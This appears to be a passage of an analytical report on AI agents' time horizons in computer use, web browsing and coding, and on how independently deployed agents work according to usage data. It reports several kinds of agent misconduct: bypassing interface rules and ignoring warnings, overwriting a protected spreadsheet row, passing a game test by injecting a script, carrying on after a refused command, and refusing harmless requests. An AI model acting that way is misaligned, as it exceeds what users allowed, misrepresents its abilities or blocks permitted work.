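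The scores in the table do not clearly support that ranking, since Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that involve unstated facts than on those that require visual precision. The researchers instead base the ranking on a review of individual runs, meant to establish whether an agent had reached a given challenge and failed because of it. This is sensible, because an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the task's label, but it makes the ranking depend on the reviewers' judgment.

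Agents that work through a screen also get less help finding their mistakes. In coding, tests can reveal that a change broke something, whereas an expenses website may accept a claim once the required boxes contain text, even if the text is wrong. In 84% of Opus 4.7's runs, the final result was at least partly plausible but broke a specific requirement, such as a value or file format. The models in the analysis spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

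Better feedback helps only if agents use it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) describes similar failures in a browser and a terminal. In the browser, a page loaded slowly behind a pop-up, and the agent acted as if it had reached one person's profile while the screen still showed another's. In the terminal, the system refused permission for a command, and the agent carried on as if the command had worked. The terminal had explicitly reported the failure, so the fault here was in how the agent handled the message.

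*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on questions that required web research. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. An AI model did the labelling. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures do not show how often agents catch errors in general. But they suggest that agents struggle with screen work partly because they are generally weak at checking, which coding agents can partly offset by running tests.

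It is less clear how much agents still struggle to use the mouse. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that they mostly manage basic control but fail to keep track of the task. Yet it also labels 46% of Opus 4.7's runs and 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as having problems with reading or locating things on the screen. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 20%, but that model did most of its work through code.

Tests that track each stage of a task also find errors in how agents control the computer. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Common errors included faulty clicks and actions irrelevant to the goal. Newer models are better at finding the right place to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this on detailed screenshots of professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and its predecessor,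 GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Browsing live websites

Web agents are much better at finding information than at carrying out transactions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Transactions such as booking an appointment or applying for a job require the agent to enter the right personal details in a series of forms, each with its own rules.

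*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such transactions with 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. A person first completed each task so that the researchers could identify the request that would place the order or submit the application. When an agent tried to send that request, the researchers' software recorded and blocked it. An AI judge then compared the agent's attempt with the person's and marked it as a pass or fail.

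Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 33.3%, while Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the results, which could have biased them in its favour, but human reviewers gave it a slightly higher score of 34.6%.

Familiarity with software did not seem to help agents with these forms. Averaged across the eight models, they completed about 17% of tasks in the software development category and 18% of all tasks. An agent that can write excellent code may still fail to fill in a web page such as a developer's account page.

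The low scores reflect more than limited ability. Some sites blocked the agents as suspected bots, and some agents refused harmless requests or stopped before the final submission. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that required a phone code or government identification, but an agent that could have completed one of the remaining tasks still failed if the site blocked it.

Newer models do better on at least some live websites. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 web tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5, at a total cost of $580.87. Browser Use makes the software that connected the model to the browser. Because its tasks include searching and extracting information as well as filling in forms, the result cannot show how much agents have improved at the transactions in ClawBench.

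### Coding tasks that need a screen

Comparisons of coding with computer use usually involve different tasks, but *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang et al., 2026) tested agents on the same 105 software tasks under two conditions. In one, agents could read and edit the code, run commands and use tests. In the other, they could also see the running program and operate it with a mouse and keyboard.

GPT-6 Astra completed 11.3% of the tasks with code alone and 59.9% when it could use the screen, averaged over four kinds of software. The improvement came mainly from tasks where some requirements appeared only in the program's own materials, such as a drawing of interlocking gears. When the instructions and code contained all the requirements, adding the screen made almost no difference on average.

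This experiment shows that excellent coding ability cannot replace the ability to read and operate an interface. It does not show that the same work is harder on a screen, because agents without the screen often lacked information they needed and were almost bound to fail. Even with the screen, Astra completed only 38% of the game tasks, where it had to follow movement and timing, compared with 80% of the tasks that involved running and configuring services. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 10.3% of the game tasks both with and without the screen.

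Coding agents also do worse when nobody tells them what is wrong. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 web applications, each with a real bug, and told them only which part of the program to examine. The best agent fixed 59.0% of the bugs. When the researchers gave five agents a full description of each bug, the agents' success rates rose from 35–52% to about 96%.

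Most of the difficulty lay in recognising the bug. In one application, a board shared with a colleague did not appear in the colleague's sidebar. Four agents reached the screen with the empty sidebar. Claude Opus 5 decided this was intended, because the program's existing tests did not expect the sidebar to change, and GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. The five agents that received full descriptions ran on other models, but their results suggest that such a bug is easy to repair once it is an ordinary coding task with a clear goal.

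Agents rarely looked for this visual evidence unless told to. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to test in the browser, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser on two of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on six. GLM 5.3's success rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, but Luna's fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Success depended on whether agents tried the right sequence of actions and understood what they saw. The agents that used the browser most were not the most successful.

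### Going around the screen with code

If agents are better at writing code than at clicking, they could avoid graphical interfaces wherever possible. An agent that needs to change 200 cells in a spreadsheet can write a short script instead of selecting each one. A short task horizon for mouse and keyboard use would then matter only when the agent had no other way to do the task.

GPT-5.5 already worked mostly this way on OSWorld 2.0, spending 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between code and the screen. When Opus 4.7 took one action at a time, the two completed almost the same share of tasks, 13.0% and 13.9%, but GPT-5.5 generated only a quarter as many tokens because it relied more on code.

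The shortcut fails when the result has to remain usable in the original program. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the file behind a spreadsheet directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. In another task, it was supposed to follow a video tutorial to create a presentation with editable animated objects. It instead produced a sequence of finished images, which could show the right movement but didn't let a user edit the objects.

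Agents can also bypass rules that exist only in the interface. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs. Examples include forcing programs to close, changing system settings and reusing a login session to act without going through the web page. In one run, an agent repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. These methods may help an agent finish a task, but many employers would not want an assistant to use them on a work computer.

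Successful shortcuts can make agents look better at using screens than they are. In one task, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 passed by adding a script to the page that detected the obstacles and pressed the keys. This took programming skill but gave no evidence that GPT-5.5 could have played the game from screenshots. Steelman Labs argues in an opinion piece, *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), that such workarounds do not carry over to real screen work. The OSWorld 2.0 examples support that for programs in which information or editable results are accessible only through the interface, but an ordinary file conversion may not require the screen.

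### How far the gap has closed

Agents improved quickly on OSWorld 2.0 after its release. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without an internet connection, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, and Sol about 75. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 20.6%, which counted only fully completed tasks. The corresponding partial score in June was 54.8%, on the full set of tasks.

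Scores for strict completion have also risen. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.25% for Sai, an agent from Simular AI. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its Fable run, which may explain part of the improvement. Simular helped create the benchmark and reported its own result. An agent that scores 41.7% still makes at least one error or omission in more than half of the tasks.

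These scores imply horizons of about 33 minutes for Sai and 65 minutes for Fable 5.1, using the same rough calculation as before. The best score in June implied about 20 minutes. The implied horizon for screen-based work has therefore doubled roughly 0.7 to 1.7 times in a few months, provided that changes to the test don't explain too much of the difference.

Software horizons have also grown. METR's November 2026 results suggest that the best agents can now complete software tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. If so, their software horizon is still about 37 to 73 times as long as these estimates for computer use. The software figure comes from different models and a new set of tasks, so the ratio is too uncertain to show whether the gap has narrowed since 2025, but it doesn't suggest that the gap has nearly closed.

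Scores for the newest models can make the gap between coding and computer use look much smaller, but comparing scores from two tests reveals little about horizons unless their tasks are equally long. Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of software tasks in a terminal, and 19 percentage points lower, at 46.9%, on Agents' Last Exam 1.1, which it classes as computer use. Agents' Last Exam is also a poor measure of work in graphical software, which is the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*.

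Limited ability still holds agents back on on-screen tasks that take people an hour or more and require every detail to be right. The best systems complete about nine in ten short desktop tasks, so if people still do not let agents do these unsupervised, limited ability is a much weaker explanation. The remaining failures may be too damaging, or the agents may lack access to the programs and records they need.

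## Where agents are deployed and how independently they work

Agents now complete most short desktop tasks in benchmarks, but benchmarks don't measure whether people let them do such work unsupervised. Evidence of that comes from usage records, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company sees only the agents that run on its own models. Academic surveys cover a wider range of products but have far less data.

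### What a count of tool calls shows

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of its public API. Claude sorted the calls by field because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Random error is below half a percentage point in a sample this large, so any serious error would have to come from what Anthropic counted or how Claude sorted it.

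*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the title of The Decoder's news report on the study, overstates this result. About half of the calls were for something other than software engineering. Coding may also account for a much smaller share of jobs than of calls.

Suppose a coding job takes 50 calls, as the agent opens files, edits them and reruns the tests, while any other job takes five. If coding accounts for 50 of every 100 calls, those 50 calls complete one coding job and the remaining 50 complete ten other jobs. Coding then has half of the calls but only 9% of the jobs. More generally, if coding has a share s of all calls, and a coding job takes r times as many calls as another job, then

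coding's share of jobs = s / (s + r × (1 − s)).

When s is one half, coding's share of jobs is 33% if r is 2 and 9% if r is 10. The value of r is unknown, and Anthropic cannot work it out from its API records because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a single session. Since r is probably above 1, coding's share of jobs is probably below half.

Anthropic cannot tell from the API records whether a call did real work or was part of a test, so a company testing a coding agent on a thousand practice bugs would add to software's share. It also cannot see the rest of the system a customer has built around Claude.

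### Counting sessions, users and systems

The order of the fields is almost reversed in Claude Cowork, an office agent for people who would rather work in a chat window than in a programmer's terminal. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorted 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 by type of work, covering more than 600,000 organisations. Business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or gathering scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4% of sessions, and writing and other content made up 16.4%. Software development accounted for 8.7%, running servers and other infrastructure for 7%, legal work for 1.3%, and customer support for 0.8%.

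Coding's share is small mostly because developers who want code usually open Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of Cowork. The share for business operations is large partly because there were no separate categories for marketing, finance or human resources. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so the sample gives shares but not total volume. Without totals for both products, coding's share of Cowork and Claude Code combined cannot be calculated.

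People use Claude Code for more than coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In 56% of them, the main aim was to write, fix or test code or to coordinate other agents. In 17% it was to operate software, in 14% to plan or to understand an existing system, and in 13% to analyse data or write prose. Over the seven months, the share spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. These figures cover only sessions in which a person takes part. Anthropic notes that automated use is a substantial share of activity, and we would expect it to have the least supervision.

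OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June. Developers were the largest group. Knowledge workers, who mainly use Codex for work such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts, made up about 20% and were growing more than three times as fast.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among people with individual accounts and 189-fold among those with organisational accounts. But these groups started very small. Dividing a million knowledge workers (one fifth of 5 million) by 137 or 189 gives only about 5,000 to 7,000 in August 2025. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's "non-developers" also include people who use Codex for hobbies, study or their own finances.

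The method probably also exaggerates the growth. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to label each request, then assigned each user their most common label from the 30 days before 11 June 2026. They then counted how many users in each group had been active at earlier dates, back to the previous summer. Anyone who tried Codex for office work in 2025 and stopped using it before May 2026 would have no label, and so would be missing from the starting count. The estimates also come from a 3% sample of users, which might have included only about 200 knowledge workers at the start.

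Although the number of non-developers using Codex has grown, the most common kinds of request for the average user were still engineering operations, writing code, understanding code, managing applications and checking code. The classifier sorted requests by the result the user wanted, so a request to summarise a contract counted as document work even if the agent wrote a script to do it. In companies outside OpenAI, staff in sales, marketing and recruiting often asked for documents and similar products. But a person's job is an unreliable guide to the domain of their requests. Within OpenAI, more than a quarter of business staff's work with Codex was engineering or coding.

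How far lawyers seem to lag behind engineers also depends on whether usage is averaged per person or pooled. Johnston and colleagues calculated what share of people's AI output, measured in tokens, came from Codex rather than the chatbot ChatGPT. Among users with organisational accounts, the share averaged 26.8% for engineers and 1.9% for legal workers, a fourteen-fold difference. When the researchers pooled all the tokens in each profession, the shares were 88.3% and 17.6%, a fivefold difference. Pooling gives more weight to heavy users, and although most people in both professions had not taken up Codex, those who did used it a great deal.

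Surveys can count agents regardless of how much each one does. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and identified 86 systems in regular use or on trial with real users. Of the 69 systems it could sort by field, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, and one system could serve several fields. With so few systems, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the order of the three fields could easily be different.

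The survey probably understates how much agents are used for coding, because it reached people who build agents, and a company that wants a coding agent can subscribe to Codex or Claude Code instead of building one. It would also count a coding agent with a million users the same as a bank's internal tool with a few hundred. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at Berkeley, an online course and their professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each kind of agent is.

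| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public API | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly 50% software engineering |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Sessions with a person | October 2025 to April 2026 | 56% writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating agents; 17% operating software |
| Anthropic, Cowork | Sessions | May 2026 | 8.7% software development; 7% infrastructure |
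| OpenAI, Codex | Weekly users | June 2026 | About 20% knowledge workers; developers the largest group |
| Pan and colleagues | Agent systems | April to November 2025 | 48% technology; 44% finance and banking |

Researchers can also count the tools that developers make for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. This approach does not depend on a laboratory's private records, but it shows only what agents could do, and some tools may rarely run. The study also notes that existing research on usage focuses on American platforms and includes little about Chinese ones, so the figures above may not apply worldwide.

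Coding is therefore the largest single use in most of these records, outside a product made for office work.

### What agents do without being asked

To measure independence, Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of each tool call on its public API from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more independent actions. Claude also scored the risk of each action on a 1 to 10 scale, where 1 meant no consequences if the action went wrong and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster. The table lists some of the clusters with unusually high autonomy or risk.

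| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks that steal login details | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Routine checks of a system's health and status | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and reporting urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
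| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Some of the most independent actions are outside coding. Cryptocurrency trading, meeting reminders and email monitoring all score almost three points higher than deploying bug fixes, a central part of software work. Status checks are harder to classify because they monitor computer systems but don't necessarily involve programming. Security work has the highest score in the table, but Anthropic believes much of it is testing. Anthropic also cannot tell whether the trades used real money, so meeting reminders and email monitoring are more convincing examples.

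These tasks are also very easy. A person could send a meeting reminder in a minute. The agent probably scores high on autonomy because a schedule or an incoming message triggers it without anyone asking. This kind of independence requires reliability but not a long time horizon, so a high autonomy score is not a sign that the agent is doing difficult work.

Independence also varies widely within fields. Small changes to code scored between 3 and 4, about the same as booking a restaurant. Agents that entered machine-learning models in data science competitions scored above 6, as did those that sorted customer service requests. Claude assigned the scores using its general judgment, without fixed criteria for each score, so they are better for ranking actions than for measuring how much more independent one is than another.

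Across the whole sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper limits. But Anthropic can't see reviews that happen outside the API, such as when a clerk reads each letter an agent drafts before posting it. If enough customers check the work this way, the true figure could be higher than 73%.

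People were less involved in complex work. They were visibly involved in 87% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Its examples of complex tasks are all from software and security, so the pattern might not hold for a complicated tax return or legal case, where checking the finished work is harder.

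### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. In early 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

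This growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that something besides model ability contributed to it, such as growing trust, more ambitious projects or product improvements. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would smooth out a jump, as would users moving gradually to each new model. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within about a month. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

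Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Programmers who no longer approve each edit may still be watching the agent and step in when it goes wrong.

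Anthropic sees this change as a gradual build-up of trust. Some of it might simply reflect that Claude Code asks for approval by default and new users may not yet have changed the setting. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. Separating these explanations would require following the same people over time.

Claude Code also limits its own independence by stopping to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to get a password or other access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

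Agents and users also make different kinds of decisions. Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each Claude Code session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. For example, a user might decide that a website needs a search box and leave Claude to choose which files to change.

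Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when users kept control of how to do the work and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. Prompts from experts led to about 12 actions, and those from novices to about five. Experts don't necessarily supervise less, though. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must follow can ask for more work in one instruction and still check the result closely.

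People have also begun to give agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that in May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than an hour. The share who made a request that would take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. They used an AI model to estimate these times from the requests of a small sample of users, all of whom had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

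Counting users in this way makes large requests look more common than they are. If one request in a hundred is for a full day's work, someone who makes ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one that large, and someone who makes a hundred has a 63% chance. The share of users making such requests could therefore rise just because people use Codex more. The figures also describe what users asked for, whether or not the agent succeeded.

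Few people outside OpenAI supervise several agents at once. In one week of June 2026, 67.4% of Codex users with organisational accounts never ran two agents at the same time, and most of the others never ran more than two.

### The same work in different products

People can produce the same kind of output with different amounts of supervision. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, rated sessions on another autonomy scale, from 1 to 5, and compared them by output. Translations and calculations scored low, and websites, games and presentations scored high. For 26 of the 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork. The average difference was 0.37 points, about two thirds of which arose because people delegated more of the work within the same kind of task.

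The difference is clearest for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork session that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one prompt from a person.

Better models explain at most part of the difference. Claude Code users chose Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. But among sessions with the less capable Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

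The comparison has two weaknesses. People who write blog posts in a coding tool may be unusually experienced users who keep detailed instructions in a file, so moving an ordinary office worker to Claude Code might not have the same effect. Anthropic also combined chat with Cowork, and in many chat sessions the user never meant to delegate anything. The result therefore can't show that people supervise Cowork more closely than Claude Code.

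The scale measures how many choices a user leaves to Claude, while the API scores measure whether the agent acts on its own. An agent that translated documents overnight with nobody watching could score low on the scale but high on the API measure. A domain's rank for autonomy may therefore depend on which measure a study uses.

### Agents beyond the two laboratories

In Pan and colleagues' survey, builders reported that 68% of their agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most of the systems (92.5%) served people, and the rest served other software. About half served the organisation's own employees. Teams said they released agents internally first because errors there did less harm and staff were available to check.

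This ten-step limit is not obviously stricter than normal practice in coding, where Claude Code takes about ten actions after an average prompt. The comparison is loose, because one step in a builder's design could include several tool calls, and the survey's figure is a maximum while Anthropic's is an average. The teams that named their models were using ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and teams may have relaxed their limits since then.

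Many of these agents work in the background. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and 15 of them had agents that did not need to respond immediately. One agent prepared requests for insurance approval on behalf of doctors, and some systems collected requests and processed them overnight. The teams typically had an expert verify the output, so even agents that ran overnight usually had little autonomy over the result.

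Some browser agents have much more freedom. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, gives its highest autonomy rating to Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity. Once a user has started a task, Comet continues without asking for approval, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. The Index describes Comet as representative of other browser agents that carry out a task without going back and forth with the user.

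That rating describes Comet's design, and people may still watch it closely or give it only trivial errands. But it shows that developers use the most independent designs even in domains where agents are not the most capable. In ClawBench's tests on live websites, the best agent completed only a third of everyday transactions, yet Comet's design allows it to attempt such work without stopping for approval.

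Johnston and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues at Perplexity, which found that people use Comet, the company's browser agent, for productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. Most use came from knowledge-intensive occupations, according to *How are AI agents used?* Browser agents thus have a much broader mix of uses than coding agents, although Perplexity's users may not be typical of people who browse the web.

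More recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Yet *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Long waits do not prove that people supervise each agent closely, because someone who runs six agents can answer only one at a time, and the other five may have to wait even if each needs only a brief reply.

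Anthropic employees in non-technical roles also have agents that monitor their email and calendars, turn messages into to-do lists and brief them before meetings. This resembles the email monitoring that scored high for autonomy on the API. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything their agents produce would take these employees half the working week. Unless they spend that much time, some output must go unread, and those agents are more independent in practice than a count of formal approvals would show.

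## Does deployed autonomy follow the horizon?

Software partly fits the pattern of agents doing more unsupervised in domains where they can do longer tasks, but few other domains have measurements of both. The table compares METR's time horizons, and the rough estimate for computer use from OSWorld 2.0, with Anthropic's records of its public API. A dash means these studies did not measure that item in a comparable way.

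| Domain | 50% horizon | Share of API activity, late 2025 to early 2026 | Autonomy score out of 10, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | About 100 minutes (early 2025); about a working week (November 2026) | Nearly 50% of tool calls | 3 to 4 for small edits; 4.8 for deploying bug fixes |
| Computer use | About 2 minutes (early 2025); very roughly 33 to 65 minutes (2026) | – | – |
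| Contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes (early 2025) | – | – |
| Office administration | – | 13% of requests | 7.5 for watching email; 7.6 for sending meeting reminders |
| Customer service | – | A few percent of tool calls at most | Above 6 for sorting requests |
| Finance | – | A few percent of tool calls at most | 7.7 for trading cryptocurrency, perhaps not with real money |
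| Driving | Doubling about every 20 months (Tesla only, to early 2025) | – | – |

Software is the only domain with a figure in every column, so nobody can calculate a correlation across domains from these data. Software has the longest horizon and the largest share of activity, but Anthropic gave higher autonomy scores to reminders and email monitoring, which a person could do in a minute or two.

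The usage records also predate the models with week-long software horizons. In late 2025, Anthropic's customers mostly used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated at about two hours.

A long horizon can lead to delegation only where people have that kind of work to hand over, so contest mathematics fits the pattern poorly. In early 2025 its horizons were as long as software's, but few employers need someone to solve contest problems. Chess is a more extreme case, because chess engines plausibly have horizons of years, according to METR.

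### Horizons relative to the length of the work

An agent with a short horizon can still be reliable if its tasks are shorter. If w is the share of a domain's tasks that take a person time t, the agent's average success is

average success = Σ w × σ(β × log₂(h / t)),

where h is the agent's 50% horizon in that domain, β is the slope, and σ is the same function as before.

Suppose β is 0.6 in two domains. A coding agent with an eight-hour horizon gets tasks that take people four hours. Its horizon is twice the task length, so it succeeds 65% of the time. A customer support agent has a horizon of only 20 minutes, but its tasks take people five minutes. Its horizon is four times the task length, so it succeeds 77% of the time.

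An agent's success rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as their typical length. If one support request in five is a dispute that takes two hours, the support agent's average success rate falls to 65%, the same as the coding agent's. Putting the average request length of 28 minutes into the formula would give 43%, far too low, because most requests are much shorter than that. If the company sends the disputes to its staff, the agent's success rate on the remaining requests is again 77%.

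By the same calculation, a coding agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 88% of half-day tasks. A computer-use agent with a horizon of 33 to 65 minutes would complete 92% to 95% of two-minute tasks, close to the top scores on the original OSWorld. Despite its shorter horizon, the computer-use agent could therefore be more reliable at its ordinary work if that work came in two-minute pieces, but tasks such as claiming expenses or preparing a purchase order take longer.

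These figures may overstate the success of agents that do short tasks, since Fithian found little difference in difficulty between software tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of support requests, a five-minute request is nearly as hard as a 20-minute one, and the support agent's success rate would be closer to 50% than to 77%, which would put it behind the coding agent.

Independent work usually requires much better odds than these. With a slope of 0.6, an agent needs a horizon about five times the length of the task to succeed 80% of the time, 30 times for 95%, and 200 times for 99%. To reach 99%, an agent needs a horizon of about 17 hours for a five-minute request and about 20 working weeks for a four-hour coding task.

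In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) used a similar calculation to explain why people still wrote their own emails when agents had horizons of about an hour. Ho estimated that a one-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to less than a minute at 99%, though METR's data are too sparse at such high success rates to confirm this. Ho also blamed missing context and the narrow range of METR's tasks. Even so, the calculation helps explain why the most independent agents in Anthropic's records do such small jobs.

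### Customer service and driverless taxis

Customer service should suit agents with modest horizons, since many requests are short. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that tasks such as automated help with payments and billing are prevalent in Anthropic's API traffic, and that Claude does a high share of customer service representatives' tasks in automated workflows. These findings and the fairly high autonomy score for sorting requests suggest that agents can work independently in customer service, though it accounts for only a few percent of tool calls.

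Anthropic's API records don't show whether agents solve customers' problems. Sorting a complaint is easier than resolving it, and each record contains only one request and one reply, so the records can't show how many customers ended up speaking to a person. A company's own count of conversations closed without staff would be more useful, although it would include customers who gave up. The count would also depend on which requests the agent received. In the earlier example, an agent that takes four fifths of the requests and resolves 77% of them closes about 61% of the total without a person.

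METR has no horizon for customer service either. To estimate one, researchers would have to time staff on a sample of requests and give the same requests to an agent. The agent's success rate might barely depend on how long a request takes staff. A refund that requires an exception to company policy may take an employee two minutes and still be harder for an agent than an explanation of account settings that takes an employee 15 minutes. In that case, the share of requests that need an exception would predict how independently agents work better than any horizon would.

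Each driverless taxi trip is short, but the car works unattended all day, so the useful measure is its failure rate per mile. If that rate is constant, as METR's driving estimate assumes, and failures come every m miles on average, the chance of completing a trip of d miles without one is e^(−d/m).

Suppose a car fails on average once every 1,000 miles and drives at 30 miles an hour. By METR's method, its 50% horizon is about 23 hours, which compares well with the software horizons of early 2026. On five-mile trips, however, it fails about once every 200 trips, so a fleet making 10,000 such trips a day would have about 50 failures a day. To fail once in 10,000 trips, the car would have to average 50,000 miles between failures.

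METR's driving data come from Tesla owners who supervise the car, so they are weak evidence about driverless taxis such as Waymo's. According to METR, Waymo does not publish the data needed to estimate a horizon. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, long before driverless cars earned significant revenue, though METR finds the claim hard to interpret. At 30 miles an hour, even 2,000 miles between failures would give a horizon of about 46 hours. If the claim was accurate, a horizon that long was not enough by itself to bring in significant revenue.

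A horizon can therefore understate how ready agents are for independent work in customer service and overstate it in driving. In both, readiness depends on how likely the agent is to fail between checks, whether it handles one billing question or a day of trips in that time, and on how often the operator can accept a failure.

### Task length and success in real use

Benchmarks give every agent the same tasks, but users choose what to delegate and can help when the agent goes wrong. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) measured how success varies with task length in actual use, from a sample of a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each piece of work would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers averaged these results by job task, using the US government's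 O*NET database of occupations, and fitted a straight line relating success to task length.

In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell so slowly that the trend line reaches 50% only when extended to about 19 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model most people in the sample used, was two hours.

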